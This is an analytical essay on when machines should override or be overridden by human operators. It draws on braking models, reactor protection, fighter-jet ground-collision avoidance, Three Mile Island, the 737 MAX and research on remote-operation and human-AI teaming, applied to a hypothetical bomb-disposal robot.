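Engineers often repeat the rule that "the human must have final authority over the automation". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this rule is right only in some contexts. A person may miss a danger, misunderstand it, or fail to predict what will happen next. Even someone who makes none of these mistakes may have no time left to act. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may then be unwise to blame her for an accident just because she had all the authority.

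They use driving to study two kinds of mistake. A driver may fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or may start to do something dangerous, such as pulling into the path of a faster car. A machine has to correct the first kind by starting an action and the second by blocking one. The bomb robot might likewise cut a failing fuse because the operator has frozen, or refuse her order to cut because a patient is still in range.

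### The braking model

In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the car's computer first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. If it finds the traffic unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If the driver doesn't seem to be, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. The computer can be wrong both about whether the traffic is safe and about whether the driver is braking.

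The letters U and S stand for a situation that really is unsafe or safe, and NA means that the person really is not acting. Quotation marks show the computer's own classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it recognises an unsafe situation as unsafe. When the situation is unsafe and the person isn't acting, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(person acts on the warning)

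If the machine acts by itself, the last factor drops out:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The probability that a person heeds a warning can't be greater than one, so a computer that acts prevents at least as many accidents as one that only warns, and more whenever people ignore some warnings. This holds even if the computer is often wrong. The model assumes that the two checks fail independently and that the brakes work when the computer applies them.

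The computer may also intervene when nothing is wrong. If the situation is safe and the person isn't acting, the chance of this is

P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This chance is the same for a warning and for automatic braking. A false warning annoys the driver and may make her distrust the system, but needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit her.

The computer could also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily sense when its own brakes are applied. The same kind of error would be a much bigger problem for the bomb robot. An operator who has chosen to wait ten minutes for the surgeon leaves the controls alone, just as one who has frozen does, so the robot could mistake one for the other.

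### An illustrative calculation

Inagaki and Sheridan put no numbers on these probabilities, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a machine detects 95% of unsafe situations and 98% of the cases in which the person isn't acting, and the person acts on 70% of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 65% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7), while machine action would prevent about 93% (0.95 × 0.98).

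Suppose also that the machine mistakes 1% of safe situations for unsafe ones. It monitors 100,000 moments in which the person isn't acting. Of these, 100 are unsafe, and each would end in an accident if nobody did anything.

| Over 100,000 moments | Warning | Machine action |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 100 | 65 | 93 |
| Wrong interventions | 979 false warnings | 979 needless actions |

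Letting the machine act prevents about 28 more accidents but leads to 979 needless actions, or about 35 for each extra accident prevented. Safe moments are far more common than unsafe ones, so even a small error rate produces many needless actions.

Whether 35 needless actions are acceptable for each accident prevented depends on what a needless action does. If a factory robot stops for two seconds whenever it wrongly detects a hand in its path, preventing one crushed hand easily justifies 35 pauses. But if one needless action in 20 caused an accident as bad as those the machine prevents, the machine would cause about 49 accidents while preventing 28. The break-even point is one in 35. Above that rate, the machine should warn the person and leave the decision to her.

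The same reasoning gives a general formula for the number of needless actions per extra accident prevented:

[P(S) × P("U"|S)] ÷ [P(U) × P("U"|U) × (1 − P(person acts on the warning))]

Here P(S) and P(U) are the shares of moments that are safe and unsafe. The machine's skill at noticing inaction cancels out, so better monitoring of the operator would not improve this ratio. Better warnings would weaken the case for machine action. If people acted on 95% of warnings instead of 70%, the machine would act needlessly about 210 times for each extra accident it prevented. However, roughly eleven of every twelve warnings in the example are false, and people who receive that many false alarms may stop responding.

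Hazardous work can change the result, because danger is more common there than on an ordinary drive. If one moment in ten were unsafe instead of one in a thousand, and everything else stayed the same, the robot would act needlessly only about once for every three extra accidents it prevented. But a robot in a strange, damaged building would probably also make more mistakes. If it mistook 30% of safe situations for unsafe ones, it would act needlessly more than nine times for each extra accident it prevented. The case for letting a robot overrule its operator therefore depends on how often it raises false alarms at sites like the one where it will work, and tests in tidier places may not show this.

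A machine can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more information, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes warnings less useful, because the person has less time to respond. The delay matters less for automatic action, since a machine can react in a fraction of a second. So where accurate detection is possible only at the last moment, the realistic choice may be between machine action and no help.

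### Protection that a person can or cannot override

The lane-change case reverses the order of the checks. The computer first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, such as frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether a faster car is coming up from behind. If it detects both, it can respond in three ways:

- A warning tells the driver not to change lanes.
- Soft protection makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder.
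- Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it.

With A for a driver who really is about to change lanes, hard protection prevents the accident with probability

P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

For a warning or soft protection, this must be multiplied by the chance that the driver gives up the manoeuvre. Hard protection is therefore the most effective of the three when the lane change is dangerous. When the lane change is safe, all three are equally likely to oppose it wrongly, but only hard protection prevents the driver from overriding it. It could therefore block a driver who needs to swerve around a child.

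Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that better engineering can easily remove these errors. Engineers tend to accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. No single threshold suits every driver, because drivers differ in skill and in how much risk they see. The computer also has to infer the driver's intention early, which is harder than detecting whether she is braking.

Inagaki and two colleagues compared these kinds of support in a driving simulator whose computer never made a mistake. When drivers ignored warnings, the warnings prevented fewer accidents than machine action did. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lanes, even though it was safer. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

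The simulated computer was always right, so errors can't explain this resistance. The drivers may have cared about control for its own sake, or they may have doubted that a real car would be so reliable. Their reluctance matters to a manufacturer that wants people to leave the system switched on, but it matters less in deciding what the bomb robot should do, because the patients would suffer the consequences of the operator's preference.

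Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines must be able to take authority in some emergencies, but they also want people to be able to take it back. Their example is soft protection, in which the machine resists the driver's action but the driver can override it by pushing harder. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, explains that a warning leaves the driver as the final authority, while soft protection leaves only a slight chance of exercising that authority. The driver has only a second or two to notice the resistance, decide that the machine is wrong and push harder.

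Regulators have worried that people will stop paying attention if a machine can rescue them. Inagaki reports that this concern led Japanese designers to make an emergency braking system that reduced the damage from collisions instead of avoiding them. He replies that such a system acts for only a few seconds, too briefly for drivers to gain anything by relying on it. That may be true during an emergency, but a driver who expects the brakes to save her could still watch the road less on every trip. The illustrative calculation leaves this out. If machine action made people less attentive, the 100 unsafe moments might become 150, and the machine would have to prevent the additional accidents before it provided any net benefit.

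Soft protection could suit the bomb robot when the operator orders a cut and the robot detects a patient in range. The robot would refuse the first order, show her what it had detected, and cut only if she confirmed with a separate key. This would catch a slip or an oversight and still let her proceed if the robot had mistaken a coat on a chair for a patient. It would not stop an operator determined to make a bad decision. Hard protection would stop her, but it would also block the cut when the robot was mistaken.

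### Automatic reactor shutdown

Nuclear plants have given machines this kind of authority for decades. Their protection systems monitor conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling when one crosses a set limit. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, these systems should start automatically for faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes. Operators should be able to start a safety system but not cancel a correct safety action. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* similarly provides for people to start a protective action by hand and requires that it then run to completion.

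The stop button on a factory robot lets a worker overrule the machine, but like automatic reactor shutdown, it is designed to make the safer outcome easy to reach and hard to undo. A needless shutdown means lost electricity for the plant's owner and extra work, because the fuel still needs cooling, but failing to shut down can damage the reactor and release radiation. The braking model supports machine action most strongly in this situation.

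ONR's rule is hard to apply because it depends on whether an automatic action is "correct". An operator who wants to cancel an action usually thinks it is incorrect. To let her cancel only incorrect actions, the system would have to identify them, and if it could always do that, it would not have started them. In practice, designers have to block some justified cancellations or allow some mistaken ones.

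The 30-minute rule is partly meant to give operators time to find out what is wrong before anyone relies on them, by having the automatic systems keep the plant safe for half an hour without help. ONR does not apply this expectation to operators' early actions to limit a severe accident, meaning one beyond the faults that the safety systems are designed to handle. People may then have to improvise, as the Daini staff did. The machine therefore has the most authority over fast faults that engineers have analysed in advance, and people have more to do when events go beyond that analysis.

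### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged plane into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up sharply. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed turn while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. As his F-16 fell towards the ground, the system levelled the wings and started a climb. He woke up during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

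Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is earlier. The laboratory also says that crashes of this type account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Both organisations helped develop it, so an independent estimate would be more convincing, but the case of the unconscious student leaves little doubt that it can save a life.

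A warning would have been useless to him because, in the model's terms, his probability of acting on it was close to zero. The system also waits until the last instant to act, which reduces needless pull-ups during low flying. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests over 103 flights without a failure. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.2% under similar conditions. That result shows how reliably the aircraft carried out the manoeuvre, but it doesn't show how often the system would interrupt a pilot who knew what he was doing.

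Auto GCAS has an override, so a conscious pilot can keep final authority. Its record is therefore weaker evidence for hard protection than it first appears. Its successes support letting a machine act when a person can't, which is different from letting it overrule a person who is awake and objects. A bomb robot could work the same way, backing away on its own if its operator collapsed or the radio link failed, and obeying her again once she could resume control.

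### Three Mile Island

The best historical case for stopping people from overriding a machine is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve correctly opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped. A control room light showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. The leak continued for more than two hours.

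During the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and an emergency system automatically began pumping water into the reactor. The operators had been trained to keep the water in one tank at a set level, and they feared that the whole cooling system was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not cut the flow, even with the valve stuck open.

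Hard protection on the emergency pumps would have prevented the damage. The operators were not careless, however. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also wrongly interfered with the same kind of emergency pumping after the same kind of valve stuck open. Engineers had warned about the problem more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed clear instructions on to the operators there.

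The accident also involved a failed machine that people needed to correct. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve by hand. A design that took away all their authority would have protected the emergency pumps but removed this remedy. Three Mile Island therefore supports blocking a particular dangerous action in a situation that engineers have analysed, while leaving operators their other powers. Even that block would need a release for when the reactor had enough water, and the release would depend on instruments, several of which went off their scales during the accident.

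### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Three Mile Island the automatic system was right and the people were wrong, but in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the machine was wrong. A Lion Air aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018, about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Transport Topics' *FAA Spells Out Design Changes Needed in Grounded Boeing Jet* reports that 346 people died.

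Both aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when it appeared too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) found that false readings from this sensor had set off MCAS in both crashes. The pilots could press a switch to move the tail surface back, but when they released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command added to the last, until the pilots could no longer counter the effect with the control column alone.

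This exposes a weakness in the illustrative calculation, which spreads the machine's 979 mistakes over 100,000 separate moments. A broken sensor causes the same mistake repeatedly during one flight. MCAS could have had an excellent average record over all flights and still have been wrong almost every time it acted on those two flights. A fair estimate of a robot's errors has to include how often they occur in succession and what effect they have when they do.

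The pilots also had, on paper, a way to override the system. After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure if the tail surface began to move by itself, but the second crash still happened. The flight recorders showed that neither crew could manage both the tail's movement and the many other effects of the sensor failure. An override in the manual is of little use if a pilot has only minutes, in a diving aircraft, to work out which of several alarms explains the others before using it.

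Boeing's redesign reduced the machine's authority. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and stops while the pilots can still counter it with the control column. The FAA also required that a safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

ONR's 30-minute rule is also based on the view that people can react too slowly, but it gives machines more authority. People may be too slow to prevent an accident in a nuclear plant, so a protection system acts for them. The regulator limited what the machine could do on the 737 MAX because people had been too slow to correct it. Slow human reactions therefore aren't enough to decide whether the person or the machine should have final authority. Designers also have to ask what will happen if the machine is wrong and nobody corrects it in time.

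The 737 MAX suggests that the bomb robot should not be free to repeat an action after the operator objects. If the robot mistook a live wire for a safe one, pulled back when she objected, and tried again five seconds later, her power to object would not protect the patients for long. A robot that had to wait for new evidence or a new order after each objection would be much safer. This limit would help with drilling and pulling, but not with the final decision to cut, because a cut needs to happen only once.

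### Limits that people choose beforehand

Someone who believes in human final authority could accept all these safety systems and still deny that a machine ever makes the final decision. Engineers decide at what pressure a reactor shuts down and how close to the ground an aircraft may fly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) quotes an engineering standard under which protective action takes place at values "established in the design bases". On this view, the machine only carries out a decision that people have already made.

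In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, MacIntosh (2014) defends making such decisions in advance. He writes about autonomous weapons, but several of his reasons also apply to rescue and bomb disposal. A person may judge best while planning, before confusion and fear set in. If she expects to be tempted to change her mind for bad reasons, she can rationally commit to not reconsidering. A radio link that lets her recall the machine also gives an enemy a way to take it over.

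MacIntosh thinks some decisions should be reconsidered. A commander has reason to reconsider using a weapon if she learns that many more people will die than she expected. The horror of using it is no reason to call it off at the last moment if she knew beforehand how horrible it would be. He thinks what matters is that someone or something makes the right decision at that point, and that a robot could do so if it could detect the relevant changes.

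Suppose the commander tells the robot beforehand to cut when the fuse reaches a certain temperature. She would have a reason to cancel if she learned that a ward she believed empty still held six patients, but not if she felt dread as the temperature rose. If the robot can neither detect the patients nor receive her message, it fails the tracking condition, and it is hard to say that she still has authority over it.

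Even with a working link, the more a rule leaves open, the less the people who wrote it have decided. A rule to cut at 60 degrees leaves the robot almost nothing to decide except what the thermometer reads, while a rule to cut "when the fuse is failing and the risk to patients is acceptable" leaves it the most important judgements. If nobody can reverse those judgements at the time, the robot has final authority over the cut, even though a person wrote the rule.

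The two 737 MAX crashes are evidence against the view that people keep final authority over a machine just by choosing its limits. People at Boeing chose when MCAS would act, how far it would move the tail and how soon it would act again, but nobody decided that those two aircraft should dive. If choosing the limits counted as final authority, people had it in both crashes, and requiring it would have protected nobody on board. People want humans to have final authority mainly because designers can't foresee everything, so a decision made years earlier can't replace a person who can see that something has gone wrong.

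Limits set in advance do preserve responsibility. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, places the main responsibility for nuclear safety on the organisation that holds the site licence. It does not allow the organisation to delegate that responsibility, however much of the protection is automatic. An employer could accept the same responsibility for a bomb-disposal robot that refuses some of its operator's orders. The employer would then have to answer for the refusals, including any that lead to deaths.

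## How well people judge from a distance

An employer can keep the bomb technician behind a blast wall and still let her decide whether to cut. This compromise seems to satisfy both those who want workers out of danger and those who want a person to decide, but it depends on her being able to judge the fuse and the wards nearly as well through a robot as she could in person.

Distance can weaken an operator's judgement in different ways, depending on how she controls the robot. If she steers it herself, she may not see, hear or feel enough to decide well. If she supervises a robot that chooses its own actions, she may have all the information she needs but not use it, because the robot is usually right and she has stopped checking.

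### What a remote operator loses

A technician kneeling beside a bomb can turn her head, lean in to judge a gap, smell leaking fuel and feel a screw start to give. When she works through a robot, she usually sees a flat picture of a small part of the room and has to guess how far the robot's blade is from the wire. Luckcuck notes in *Autonomous Robots in Hazardous Environments* that radiation shielding also restricts the operator's view in nuclear work.

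Remote operators need what engineers call situation awareness. According to *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), they must perceive what matters to the task, understand it, and anticipate what may happen after the next command. An operator inspecting a site has to judge whether the robot will fit through a gap, remember the route, and work out how each camera view relates to the robot's body, while someone standing in the room does most of this without thinking.

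*Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations* cites an experiment in which people were slower and less accurate by remote control than by hand, even at the simple task of picking up and placing objects. Force feedback, which lets an operator feel resistance, made remote control more accurate.

A remote reading can also be accurate and still mislead. In an account from 2026, a vibration reading at an electricity substation looked like a fault, but roadworks had caused it, and engineers had to go to the site to find out. A more precise vibration sensor would not have helped, because the engineers needed to know what was happening on the road. A camera facing the road might have helped, if somebody had thought to install one. The bomb team has the same problem, but sending someone to look would put that person back beside the bomb.

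### How rescue-robot operators spend their time

Robin Murphy and her colleagues studied operators steering robots by remote control during a 16-hour disaster drill. According to their paper, *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), the operators spent more time gathering information than navigating. In recordings of five operators' runs, the robots stood still for 49% of the time.

About half of the operators' statements were about noticing things or working out what those things meant, but only 16% described the surroundings or connected the robot's view to something the operators already knew. They had trouble fitting that view into their understanding of the site, and made up for it by talking to teammates.

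Operators need to stop the robot and look around to judge carefully. That takes minutes, and when rescuers used robots at the World Trade Center in 2001, the average run lasted only six or seven minutes. There may be even less time if a fuse is about to fail. The exact percentages are a poor guide to modern robots, since they come from five people using equipment that is now more than twenty years old.

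The design of the screen affects which parts of the situation an operator understands. Eight search-and-rescue experts tried one interface built around a map and another built around video. They understood the robot's location and condition better with the map, and its surroundings better with the video. The bomb operator needs both kinds of information to judge whether the person on her screen is within range of the blast.

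### Signal delay

A remote operator sees the scene as it was a moment ago, and her command takes effect a moment after she gives it. If something goes wrong while the robot is moving, the distance it travels before it stops is at least

speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

Suppose the blade moves at 5 centimetres per second, the picture arrives 200 milliseconds late, the operator takes another 200 milliseconds to react, and her command to stop takes 100 milliseconds to reach the robot. The blade will travel 2.5 centimetres after touching the wrong wire before the command arrives.

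In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot with command delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings showed signs of extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

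Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds because they found no further significant change between 400 and 500. That limit seems too generous, since performance had already fallen when the delay reached 300 milliseconds. With only ten participants, they could also have missed a further decline.

Delay impairs faster tasks more. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a humanoid robot copying its operator's movements returned a ping-pong ball in 80% of attempts with a delay of 50 milliseconds but only 20% with a delay of 200, though the researchers ran just ten trials per task. Better operators might not solve the problem. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a computer program steered in 180 simulated drives. It stayed in its lane reliably until the video delay reached about 150 milliseconds, and by 225 it rarely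 finished the course.

All these tasks require constant correction, but deciding whether to give the surgeon ten more minutes does not. A delay of a quarter of a second should therefore make little difference to that decision. Delay is a stronger reason to let the robot control how its blade moves than to let it decide whether to cut.

Very long delays can also make a human decision come too late. Luckcuck says a radio signal between Earth and Mars takes about 14 minutes on average, so a rover heading for a crater will have fallen in before anyone on Earth learns of the danger. Bomb squads work much closer to their robots, but if the radio link fails, they too won't learn of a danger until the link returns.

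### Restoring touch and depth

Engineers can return some of what distance takes away. The largest body of evidence on touch comes from surgery, where a surgeon at a console moves instruments inside the patient. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* combines 56 studies of systems that let surgeons feel contact. It measures the benefit with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

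*g* = (average with feedback − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The benefit was 0.83 for completion time and 1.5 for accuracy, both large by the usual standards. Feedback also reduced the force that surgeons applied, except among experts, who may already have learned to judge force by sight. That would be consistent with Weber and Schneider's earlier analysis, cited in *Surgeon-Centered Analysis of Robot-Assisted Needle Driving Under Different Force Feedback Conditions*, in which touch feedback reduced force less when surgeons could see depth.

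Other ways of conveying touch may add little. In *Remote Surfaces at Your Fingertips* (2026), 21 people steered a robot along a path using a touchscreen. Their accuracy was almost the same whether they felt contact through the screen or saw a cue for it.

Virtual reality headsets restore some sense of depth. *Immersive Human-in-the-Loop Control* (2024) summarises earlier research in which these displays raised success rates and shortened tasks, although they can make users feel sick. *Immersive Teleoperation Framework for Locomanipulation Tasks* (2025) reports that 15 people did better inside a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene than with two camera views. But everyone used the camera views first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

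*PUPPET* (2026) compares doing a task in person, through an ordinary screen and through a headset. Headset users reported a lower workload than screen users and were about as confident as people working in person. Every trial succeeded under all three conditions, so the success rate can't show whether the headset users' confidence improved their performance.

Greater confidence could even make the bomb disposal operator more dangerous. She may ask for another camera angle if she knows that her picture is poor, but she may not think about what a headset leaves out if it makes her feel as though she is in the room. These experiments measured how well people handled objects, and participants never had to decide whether to do the task at all.

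### Watching a machine that is usually right

When a robot chooses its own actions, a remote operator may need more than a perfect video link to judge them well. Bainbridge explained in 1983 that operators are badly prepared for the abnormal conditions automation leaves to them, because people lose skills they don't practise and even a motivated person can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. She concluded that the automated systems that need an operator least often may need the most investment in operator training.

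Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking a machine less than its reliability justifies. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people perform several flight tasks in a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Participants caught the system's failures more than twice as often when its reliability varied as when it stayed constant. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A bomb-disposal operator is therefore more likely to miss a robot's mistakes if she has to answer the radio and brief the hospital while supervising it.

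In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the machine failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do. This suggests that it would be safer for the robot to outline the fuse on the operator's screen and report its temperature than to recommend a cut.

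Skill loss seems to affect thinking more than manual control. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position or recognise a failed instrument. A remote technician might likewise still handle the gripper well but get worse at working out what an unfamiliar fuse is.

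There is similar evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

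A supervisor also needs time to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of automated driving in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond when they had to take control. Averages from individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. A driver can respond by braking before she understands what is wrong. The bomb operator has no equally safe first response, since both cutting and waiting can kill, and she could still be blamed for a decision she had no time to make.

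### The evacuation experiment

People may trust a robot even after seeing it fail. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in a simulated fire in 2016. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it entered the wrong room first and drove around in a circle twice.

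Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had used to enter the building.

In the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. In tests of other kinds of failure, some people followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Even when it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave the way they had come in.

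The sample behind this result was small. Georgia Tech counted 42 volunteers, mostly students. Of these, 26 took part in the main experiment, which leaves only 16 for all the other variations combined. Only 13 of the 26 had seen the robot perform badly, and although all 13 followed it, that is compatible with about a fifth of the wider population refusing to. Every volunteer met a robot, so the experiment can't show how many would have used the marked exit without one. Following the robot in the main experiment was also not obviously foolish, because it pointed to an actual exit and the volunteers could reasonably have assumed that an emergency robot had information about the building's layout.

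Earlier studies used simulations without a realistic emergency and found that people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The pressure of the smoke and alarm may explain the difference. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) says his group's research shows that people tend to overtrust robots. He helped run the original experiment, so this is not independent confirmation.

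These volunteers were also in the building and had no duty to check the robot's advice. A trained operator working at a distance might be calmer and more suspicious. But she would still be under pressure to act quickly on the advice of a machine built for the job, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that she would question it just because she had seen it fail.

### People with AI against the better of the two

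If the robot advises and the operator decides, the two together should do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this idea using 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI first with people alone, and then with either people or AI alone, whichever had done better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI, almost all of them new. The results, in Hedges' *g*, were similar:

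| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI usually helps people, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the two would alone. There was some reason to expect improvement, because the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain among its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. The 2026 update found a loss again, though only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the update's searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

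Whether the person or the AI was better at the task matters more for final authority than the averages do. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the person made the final decision. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same experiment show how this happens. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

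Current robots often fail to act on hazards that they can describe, so bomb disposal is probably closer to the bird task, where a person's final decision improves the result. But if the technician moves behind the wall and has to rely on a poor video link, she will be worse at judging the fuse, while the robot's judgement will stay the same. If her judgement became worse than the robot's, her veto would lead to more deaths on average.

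Most of these experiments were desk tasks, and they usually counted every error equally. The bomb team should weigh errors by the harm they cause. An operator who wrongly overrules the robot in five trivial cases but prevents one explosion makes the human and robot together less accurate but much safer.

### Training, workload and advance decisions

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 review is too pessimistic because most of its studies gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

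Berger and colleagues compared studies in which the AI explained its advice, some with feedback and some without. The human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and better when there was (*g* = +0.30), though the range of plausible values for the second result included zero. No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so another difference between the studies could explain the result.

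Bomb disposal provides very little feedback of this kind. An operator who refuses a cut may never find out whether it would have been safe. She would have to learn from drills where the trainers know the right answer, and the robot should be wrong in some of them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced a decision aid's failures during training checked its later advice more carefully, although this did not eliminate the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster if they had already done one takeover in the same experiment.

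A bomb squad can also return part of the work to the operator at intervals. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1996 that people who did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session were better at catching the machine's failures afterwards. The operator could, for example, steer the robot by hand on some routine jobs that it could do alone.

Supervising fewer robots helps as well. A standard estimate of how many robots one person can handle is

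number of robots = 1 + (time a robot can work alone ÷ time it then needs from the operator)

If each robot works alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle at most five robots, with no spare time. If the robots need her at random moments, then while she is busy with one, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four also needs her. With two robots, the chance is 20%.

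In 2009 Huadong Wang, Michael Lewis and colleagues asked people to search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Overall performance improved from 4 to 8 robots and got worse from 8 to 12, while performance per robot fell at each step. A search team might accept lower performance per robot to cover more ground, but a team making decisions that could kill someone should assign at least one person to each robot, and perhaps two, because operators in the Miami drill relied on teammates to make sense of what they saw.

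Dividing the work beforehand may help more than asking one person to check everything. In the 2026 update, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. The 2024 review had just three experiments with a division fixed in advance, and their average gain (*g* = +0.22) could have been due to chance. The bomb team could let the robot measure temperature and hold the blade steady while the operator works out who is still in the building.

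Setting the rules for cutting before the robot goes in would also leave the operator less to judge from a distance. If the commander had ruled out any cut during surgery unless the fuse passed a certain temperature, the operator would have to establish whether surgery was under way and whether the fuse had passed that temperature, instead of weighing every life in the building. There is little direct evidence that such rules reduce fatal errors.

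### A trial of fatal decisions

Researchers could measure the effect of distance by giving experienced technicians the same set of staged emergencies, with inert devices and actors as patients. In some cases the right choice would be to cut, and in others to wait. Chance would determine how each technician worked on each case:

- in person, beside the device
- by remote operation through an ordinary screen
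- by remote operation with a headset and force feedback
- supervising a robot that recommends when to cut, through the same headset

Comparing the first three would show how much distance impairs judgement and how much of that loss better equipment reverses. Comparing the last two would show how the robot's recommendation helps or harms judgement, provided the robot was sometimes wrong. The judges would count any decision that would have killed someone, including a decision to wait too long.

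If technicians made a fatal error in 10% of cases in person and 15% remotely, a study would need about 680 decisions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-four technicians would produce that many if each worked through 20 cases per condition, but the study would need more technicians because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

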